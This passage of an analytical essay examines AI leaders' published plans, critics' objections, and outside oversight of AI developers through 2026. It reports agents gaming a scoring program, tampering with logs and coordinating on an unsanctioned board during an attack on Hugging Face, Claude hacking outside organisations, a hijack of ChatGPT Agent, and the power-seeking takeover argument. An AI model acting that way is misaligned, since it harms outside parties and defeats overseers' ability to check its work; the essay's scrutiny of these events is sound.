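Most critics of the leaders' essays could object only after publication, but Altman sent Nate Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and Beyond* and asked for comments. At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

### What OpenAI changed before publication

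In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares later published his remarks beside the draft and published versions of each passage, omitting a few lines of the draft at Altman's request. Companies rarely consult people who want them to stop, and one reader wished that factory farms would show their plans to animal charities in the same way.

| Passage | Draft | Published version |
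|---|---|---|
| Why release weaker models first | To "avoid" having one shot to get it right | To "minimize" such scenarios |
| If the harms of release outweigh the benefits | OpenAI would change "our plans" | OpenAI would change "our plans around continuous deployment" |
| Safety and capabilities | They often have to advance together | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |
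| OpenAI's approach to alignment research | A sentence referring back to it | Deleted |

Others also reviewed the draft, so Soares may not have prompted every change.

The first change was to the wording of OpenAI's case for gradual release. Soares did not think that releasing weak models first would help with the one-shot problems he expects, and he suspected that the argument was a rationalisation for the enjoyable work of making models more capable. The revised wording says that gradual release is meant to "minimize" such problems, which is more honest because it implies that some may remain. But OpenAI did not say what it would do about those, and its policy stayed the same.

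The sentence about the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is the best addition. Soares had written that if progress in capabilities paused, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on. OpenAI did not accept that, but it acknowledged that safety needed to gain ground. It gave no current ratio, target or unit, though, and capabilities can pull further ahead of safety even as the ratio rises. Suppose, in invented units, that safety advances by 1 and capabilities by 10 in one year, and by 3 and 20 in the next. The ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.15, but capabilities pull ahead by 17 units in the second year, compared with 9 in the first. Soares had made much the same point in his comment, writing that people would die even if the ratio became slightly better.

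The revised sentence about plans narrowed OpenAI's promise. Soares had called the draft sentence vague and asked OpenAI to spell it out. OpenAI then specified which plans would change, but not what would lead it to change them. A reader of the draft could have taken "our plans" to include training more powerful models, whereas the published version covers only releasing them. Even so, one commenter on Soares's post took the final version to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop and reassess if things went badly.

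The deletion may have hurt readers most. In 2022 OpenAI had published a plan for alignment that included training AI systems to do alignment research themselves. Soares objected that this basically would not work unless the early systems were already very aligned. The essay dropped its sentence about the plan, but OpenAI kept pursuing it, and in July 2023 announced a team to build an automated alignment researcher. Readers of the February essay therefore could not weigh a disputed assumption on which the company still relied.

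Soares concluded that Altman had cut and rephrased text "so as to admit more models", sometimes including Soares's own, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. Soares partly blamed himself for being too polite, and added blunter versions of his comments. In one, he wrote that OpenAI looked likely to get everyone killed.

Altman did not have to agree with Soares, a reviewer, but a public justification has to answer serious objections. OpenAI wrote that even if the transition to advanced AI started slowly, it expected the final stages to go pretty quickly. Given that expectation, it needed to explain how years of gradual release would prepare people for a fast finish, which Soares doubted.

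OpenAI also left unanswered a more embarrassing objection, that it was already causing one of the harms on its own list. Commenting on a copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, one reader argued that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race. The reader was open to the idea that AGI arriving sooner might make coordination easier, but only if the developers were really trying to coordinate, and thought that OpenAI had done far too little.

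### The dispute over "doomerism"

Three years later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei began by warning against "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He partly blamed them for the political backlash that followed, but added that many others had thought soberly about the risks for years.

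Mowshowitz's review of the essay was mildly favourable, but he objected strongly to this part. He considered the word a slur and some of the descriptions straw men, and he thought the backlash came mainly from people with money and power at stake. He also thought it hypocritical for a writer who opens with a scene from the film *Contact* to complain about science fiction. This is a little unfair, because Amodei uses the film as an illustration, not as evidence.

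The label would matter less if Amodei had answered the pessimists' best argument. He summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model to pursue many different goals in many settings.
2. Some strategies help with all these goals, and one of the most useful is gaining power.
3. The model therefore learns to seek power, or to reason its way towards it, whatever task it has.
4. Once it is capable enough, it takes control of the world from people.

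He calls this argument too vague to prove anything. He also replies that it assumes a model that single-mindedly pursues a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically complex and inherit a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

But none of the four steps requires an AI to have a single goal. The second step is that power helps with all of its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has replied that a superintelligence that wants both paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. He adds that writers use a single goal to make the mechanism easier to explain.

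A better defence of Amodei is that an AI could have an incentive to seek power without acting on it. Most people can see how more power would help them but never try to seize it, and a model trained on human writing might be similar. The disagreement is then about whether this restraint would survive in a much more capable system. Mowshowitz expects it to fade as AI improves. Amodei's evidence comes from existing models, and nobody can yet study the ones that worry the pessimists. This supports his claim that nobody can prove doom in advance, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

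The attack on Hugging Face six months later gives the pessimists some support. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their scoring program worked. That looks more like determined pursuit of a goal than a strange personality, although the agents were not seeking power in general.

Amodei also chose opponents who were easy to refute. He places himself between people who say that AI could never turn on humans, because its builders train it to obey, and people who say that it inevitably will. He names the computer scientist Yann LeCun as someone who holds the first view, and nobody for the second. Almost everyone falls between these two positions, including Hubinger, who puts the chance of disaster at more than 10 percent, and even a critic who puts it at 90 percent. Refuting the claim that disaster is certain does not answer critics who think it is likely. Amodei has some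 excuse for addressing that claim, since Soares and Yudkowsky called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Amodei accepts a milder form of the argument. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and some destructive, and he calls the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control "a recipe for existential danger". A model might conclude, for example, that it is playing a video game where it has to exterminate all the other players. This is a large concession from the head of an AI company, and it doesn't depend on the theory he rejects.

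Amodei still describes the danger on a limited scale. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but Mowshowitz objects that such a country would quickly build something much smarter. Amodei knows this, because he writes about recursive self-improvement, but he uses the point to argue that an authoritarian country must not achieve it first, rather than to ask whether anybody could control what came afterwards.

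In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, defends both the tone and the substance of Amodei's essay. He praises Amodei for admitting that his concerns could prove moot and that the search for evidence of danger might instead find evidence of safety. He also thinks Amodei is right to warn against doomerism, because members of Congress have repeated exaggerated claims to Frazier, such as that entire jobs will immediately disappear. He advises some scepticism, given what Amodei stands to gain.

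The praise for humility is fair, since few chief executives write that people who doubt their warnings may be right. But Frazier's example shows how loosely people use the label. The exaggerations he complains of are about jobs, and Amodei's own forecast for entry-level office work was also alarming.

In Part 2, Amodei again answers the weaker opponent when he argues against the view that AI's outcome is a roll of cosmic dice. A stronger objection is that the choices that would make AI safe may not exist yet, or may take longer to find than the race allows. Hubinger raised this worry when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei replies that he believes AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz finds this the most frustrating thing about the essays, because Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but hardly argues for it.

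Critics who want a halt have drafted an example treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, contains the full text with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. The researchers acknowledge drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets, but they argue that racing would be worse.

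Their treaty may well be unachievable, since neither government has shown any wish to sign one. But Amodei needed to answer this kind of proposal in January, when he dismissed a halt partly because he saw no meaningful way to enforce it. The researchers propose a way to enforce one and acknowledge its drawbacks, and he could have explained why tracking chips would fail.

### Whom the essays address

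The acknowledgements suggest whom OpenAI and Amodei consulted. In 2023 OpenAI thanked ten people by name besides its own team, including Soares, two members of its own board, two Microsoft executives and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In January 2026 Amodei thanked eight people besides his staff, among them the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and several specialists in American policy. Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind is on both lists. At least one of OpenAI's reviewers thought the company was on course for catastrophe, but Amodei's list includes no prominent defender of the position he attacks. Neither list includes anyone consulted as a representative of the general public.

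Amodei wrote in January that he wanted to "jolt people awake", and he hoped to convince thinkers, policymakers, companies and citizens. To explain the danger, he asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state. This is a vivid way to make people take AI seriously, but it changes the questions they ask. An adviser wants to know which country will control the AI geniuses, while someone who lives near a hospital that a hostile swarm might disable would probably ask first why anybody is building such AI.

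Quartz suspected that the January essay was also written for another audience, calling it a "positioning statement" and counting twelve uses of the phrase about a country of geniuses. On this reading, a billionaire was asking society to restrain a gold rush he was helping to lead, while presenting Anthropic as the only company worrying out loud. An essay can persuade customers and legislators at the same time, so this does not show that Amodei was insincere, but it helps explain why he spends more effort distinguishing Anthropic from reckless developers and doomsayers than answering people who want no such company at all.

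By Part 2 he was writing mainly for American legislators. That makes sense for a draft law, but about 96 percent of the world's people are not American. They would also bear the risk of losing control of AI, and they cannot vote for Congress.

### Beijing and Washington

Amodei writes sympathetically about the Chinese public, who he says have "no voice in the actions of their government". If he is right, their government cannot accept or reject his reasons on their behalf, so he has more reason to address them himself. He explains why the Communist Party should not lead in AI, and many of them might agree, but he does not explain why they should accept the danger that American companies create by racing.

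The Chinese government objected to plans like the entente, Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, before he published his. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Xi Jinping's hostile reply to the slowdown proposal in 2026 was consistent with this settled position.

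That position suits a country that trails in advanced chips, and a government that censors AI at home is a poor advocate for equal access to it. But Amodei had offered a slowdown that would keep the American lead and the export controls, so Beijing's reply does not show how China would respond to limits that applied equally to both sides. Some leading Chinese scientists have already supported such limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several Chinese colleagues joined Geoffrey Hinton in proposing that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

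The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the U.S. and Chinese governments in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to discuss pacing frontier AI development at their September talks. It suggested that they define urgent safety concerns and share research, which might give them room to keep AI under human control despite their rivalry. Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026) that the governments set up the incident hotline but otherwise agreed only to keep talking.

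Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This is awkward for Amodei, who made a similar argument in January when he called it an existential imperative to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead. A reader who accepted that argument might conclude, as Trump did, that slowing down is reckless. On 29 September Trump did back more checking, though not a slowdown, when he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police" ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development", September 2026).

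Governments were describing AI in these terms before the companies' essays appeared. *Talking AI into Being*, by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022), is a close reading of the narratives and visions of the future in official AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, invoked a grand national legacy and international competition, and offered their own leadership as the answer. The governments' visions of a good future differed widely, but they all put money behind them, which helped bring about the future they had called inevitable.

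Amodei's January essay has much the same structure. It moves from inevitability to competition with autocracies, and then to a path that Anthropic has promoted. The resemblance does not make his claims false, and two scholars' close reading of four countries cannot prove anything about him. But their reading does suggest that the two governments he most needs to persuade had already heard the argument from inevitability and competition, and that each had concluded that it should lead.

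### A say for the public

The leaders do say that the public should have a say, but they differ on what it should cover.

| Text | What the public gets | On which question | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | "public consultation" | "major decisions" | None named |
| Amodei, September 2026 | "a say" | How people use the technology | Public deliberation, with more time for it |
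| Amodei, November 2026 | Oversight through law | The safety and pace of frontier AI | Congress, informed by published risk analyses |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | A decision | How much smarter than people AI should become | None named |

OpenAI's offer is the broadest on paper, since building AGI is surely a major decision. Soares said that its sentence felt like an "applause light", his term for words that invite approval without much commitment. He wanted a detailed proposal that he could endorse or criticise. The harshest critics of the race do not necessarily want to put it to a vote either. Soares agreed that the will of all humans should help to determine where superintelligence steers the future, but he expected a bad outcome if everyone voted for a favourite system of government and an AGI imposed the winner. Sharing early access to AGI with everyone sounded to him like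 putting "a nuclear bomb in every household".

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting people decide what rules AI systems should follow, and Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a model. In both exercises, the companies sought public input on how AI should behave, but not on whether they should be racing to build it or how fast.

Amodei limited the question in a similar way in September, when he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". By the time the technology is used, it and many of its dangers already exist. His November proposal goes further, because a law on the pace of development would let elected representatives decide something the companies now decide. It is the most substantial offer in the table, though only Americans would elect those representatives.

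In January Amodei gave a principled reason for keeping such laws limited. He wrote that government action, unlike voluntary action, can "coerce unwilling actors who are skeptical of these risks", and that there is some chance the sceptics are right. The concern is reasonable, but he applied it only to people who think AI is safer than he does. A company that builds powerful AI also imposes a risk on unwilling people. By the same reasoning, the chance that the pessimists are right is a reason to be careful about letting developers race.

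## Whether outsiders can check the claims

When a chief executive publishes an essay, readers can't test most of what he writes about his company, but they can test some of it later, once the company has kept or broken its promises. *Planning for AGI and Beyond* is the best essay to test this way because it is almost four years old and OpenAI made several fairly definite statements in it about how outsiders would oversee the company.

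### OpenAI's 2023 promises

OpenAI wrote that it already had a cap on shareholders' returns and a nonprofit in control. It presented the other three items in the table as things that ought to happen, so it never strictly promised them. But most readers would have assumed that a developer who called audits important was committing to have them.

| February 2023 | By December 2026 | Did OpenAI explain the change? |
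|---|---|---|
| Efforts like OpenAI's should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems" | Outsiders tested some models under voluntary agreements, but had no say over release | Not directly |
| A cap on shareholders' returns | OpenAI removed it in the reorganisation of 28 October 2025 | Yes, in May 2025 |
| A nonprofit that governs the company | The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors | Yes, after dropping a plan to end its control |
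| "great scrutiny" of all efforts to build AGI | OpenAI admitted some investigators and subpoenaed some critics | In part |
| "public consultation for major decisions" | OpenAI funded experiments on how AI should behave, but did not consult the public on whether or how fast to build it | No |

The audits began almost at once, but in a weak form. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let a team at the Alignment Research Center test the model for dangerous abilities. The team later became METR. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* repeats the team's warning that nobody could reliably judge the released model until the team had tested the final version and done some further training. METR called its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic a pilot of informal procedures, and did not want to be seen as officially overseeing either company.

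OpenAI had said it would discuss audits in more detail later in 2023, and that December the first version of its Preparedness Framework called for independent third parties to audit its test results at intervals the company would set. The April 2025 version calls for outside testing only when OpenAI judges that a release warrants it. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had given a US government institute early access to its next model.

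OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers at the American institute, CAISI, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought an attacker could not use the flaws, but then they combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and about half their attempts succeeded. An attacker could have taken control of the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites. The institute had early access, but it made these attacks on the released system, so they were not the audit before release that OpenAI had called for in 2023.

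In a letter of May 2025, Altman justified removing OpenAI's profit cap by saying that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. But the cap was meant to restrain the temptation to take risks for profit, and more rivals would not weaken that temptation. The need to raise money is a likelier reason. Around the time of the reorganisation, Altman put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at about $1.4 trillion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, and investors are reluctant to supply that much for a limited profit.

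The nonprofit's board has used its power over Altman once, when it dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Someone who had relied on the essay nine months earlier would have greatly overestimated the nonprofit's control over the company.

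In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the for-profit company run itself and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work. In May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. It did so partly because the attorneys general supervise charities in their states and had the legal authority to object. Under the terms Delaware accepted that October, a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's essay had not described this important power or anything as specific.

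OpenAI's record on outside scrutiny is mixed. In 2024 it removed contract clauses that required former employees to keep silent and allowed the company to cancel stock options it had already granted them. In October 2025 Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than previously known. Some of them had criticised its reorganisation. OpenAI said it wanted to know who funded them because of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Companies in lawsuits often issue subpoenas, but a small campaign group that receives one has to pay for a lawyer.

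Outsiders have more trouble comparing promises with conduct when the conduct happens inside the company. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its work on aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, said after resigning that the company had not kept its word. Altman then reaffirmed a commitment of at least 20 percent for safety, a broader category than alignment. Outsiders had no figures to settle the dispute.

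### Anthropic and Google

Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Anthropic kept the promise quickly, with the first team in place by 15 October. Earlier, in February 2026, the company had dropped its 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In Part 2 he wrote that a federal law on AI safety should mainly be a floor, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. But a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill at all. Nathan Calvin's complaints against the company also included a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration in the tests rather than "misaligned goals", and later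 walked the letter back. Amodei had taken a much less comfortable position in September, when he urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

In February 2025, Google deleted the commitments in its 2018 AI principles not to build weapons and not to build surveillance tools that break international norms. In a signed post explaining the change, Hassabis and Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it, which is close to Amodei's reason for racing. The post let outsiders see and dispute the change, but few of them had any say in it.

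Google has also been slow to publish safety documents. In July 2023 it joined other developers in promising the White House a public report with each major new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. Outsiders could check this promise by comparing publication dates. In August 2025 about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a later promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in its release of the same model. Developers had signed those commitments around the Seoul summit of May 2024.

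### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. They spent a total of six days there and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

The researchers could follow what the agents did to one another as well as to Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. According to a summary by the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every task in their hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.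 At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

This report affected the debate over racing. When Amodei described the swarm in September, he linked to METR's findings, so one of his main reasons for slowing down rests on evidence that someone outside both companies had examined. Readers don't have to trust a rival's account of OpenAI's failure.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 7 to 13 July, and the researchers had little time. If each researcher had read a third of the messages in six eight-hour days, they would have had about seven seconds per message, so they presumably had to search and take samples. METR had outlined in July what a thorough investigation should cover, including whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such a study could take weeks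 or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI could also remove information. The researchers say the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it, so readers know roughly how much the redactions matter, but not what was removed. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong still objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can investigate air crashes without the airline's permission.

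The attack was also only one event. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even roughly right, a single investigation of the most famous incident reveals little about how often such incidents happen.

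### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

| | Anthropic, from 15 October 2026 | OpenAI, from 16 November 2026 |
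|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, with other organisations at lower levels of access | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they may see | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | What each assessment needs, such as selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and open conversation with staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
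| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without a veto | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Anthropic built this arrangement on earlier reviews. For a 2025 risk report, the company gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that the public could not read and the answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's reviewers now do not have to ask for each document. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

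Anthropic can still redact findings that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It will generally try to share important details of this kind after an internal review. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

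Reviewers with less access also have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

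OpenAI's four agreements are much narrower. Apollo has six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main task in Amodei's proposal.

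The rule about conversations may be the most restrictive. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher mentioned over lunch that a worrying test result had gone missing, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions, not what the researcher had said.

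In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She thought only two of the four groups could really talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

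According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI fired three safety researchers shortly before the announcement over information they had shared in an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak has a grievance, but the terms support his claim. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they give employees cause to worry about talking to assessors.

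By December, Anthropic had done most of what Amodei promised, while OpenAI had started something useful that fell well short of what Altman promised. METR's team at Anthropic could find out and publish whether the company kept a new model out of research for 14 days, or why it moved its next training run to January, but nobody at OpenAI has a comparable assignment.

### Penalties

Karpf accepts that embedded evaluators are potentially a good idea, but objects to Amodei's comparison with banking. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and backs them with large fines. He argues that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without such enforcement. Anthropic has conceded that the comparison is imperfect.

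He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work at a nearby desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. An evaluator who gets the full amount from Anthropic's backers isn't independent. This reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing.

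The salary problem looks solvable for a small team. Anthropic says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, a small part of that sum. METR has other projects to fund, though, and could not match the eight-figure offers that leading engineers receive. Money also doesn't solve the problem of authority. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke at will. Anthropic has promised not to veto reports, which is valuable for as long as it keeps that promise.

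Banking also suggests that access is not enough when the evaluators are public officials. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not pushed the bank forcefully enough to fix them.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei's company proposed binding audits, a duty to report serious incidents within 15 days and an agency able to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. In September Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Karpf's objection that Anthropic is asking the government to impose Anthropic's existing practices is stronger, because its rivals would have to do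 most of the adjusting.

Part 2 would back the evaluators with penalties. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises the plan. Developers would have to assess the risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Licensing could meet Karpf's objection if evaluators' right of entry came from the licence rather than the contract and the company could not dismiss them.

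Amodei also wants to keep tort liability, which lets people sue for harm caused by someone's carelessness. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the new regulations. He wants both regulation and liability because he thinks liability alone would not make AI safe.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two proposals support each other. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would cut the chance of a $300 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A company certain to pay for the damage would save 0.5 percent of $300 billion, or $1.5 billion, on average, so it would buy the safeguard. If victims could prove carelessness only half the time, the average saving would fall to $0.75 billion, and a company that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard. Evaluators who record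 what the company knew would make carelessness easier to prove. Liability does little to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

The European Union already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. One reason may be that the scope of the reporting duty is legally unclear.

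The main US undertaking is the White House Accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. OpenAI cited the Accord when it announced its four assessors but did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. California has gone further. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the state passed two laws in September to set standards for evaluators and register them. The state also asked experts whether to require embedded evaluators by law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both laws, said a conflict of interest remains because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

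Others want the government to send its own people into AI developers. In *Send Them In*, Leicht argues that each developer should always have a few people from an outside organisation inside it, reading its Slack messages and asking to talk to its executives. He reasons that the worst risks may come from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test.

A federal law would be hard to pass because Trump opposes binding rules on AI and overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that two members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on independent evaluation and reporting, on 23 July. After November's elections the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that an override takes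 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat, supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He sees a better chance for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and protection for AI staff who speak out.
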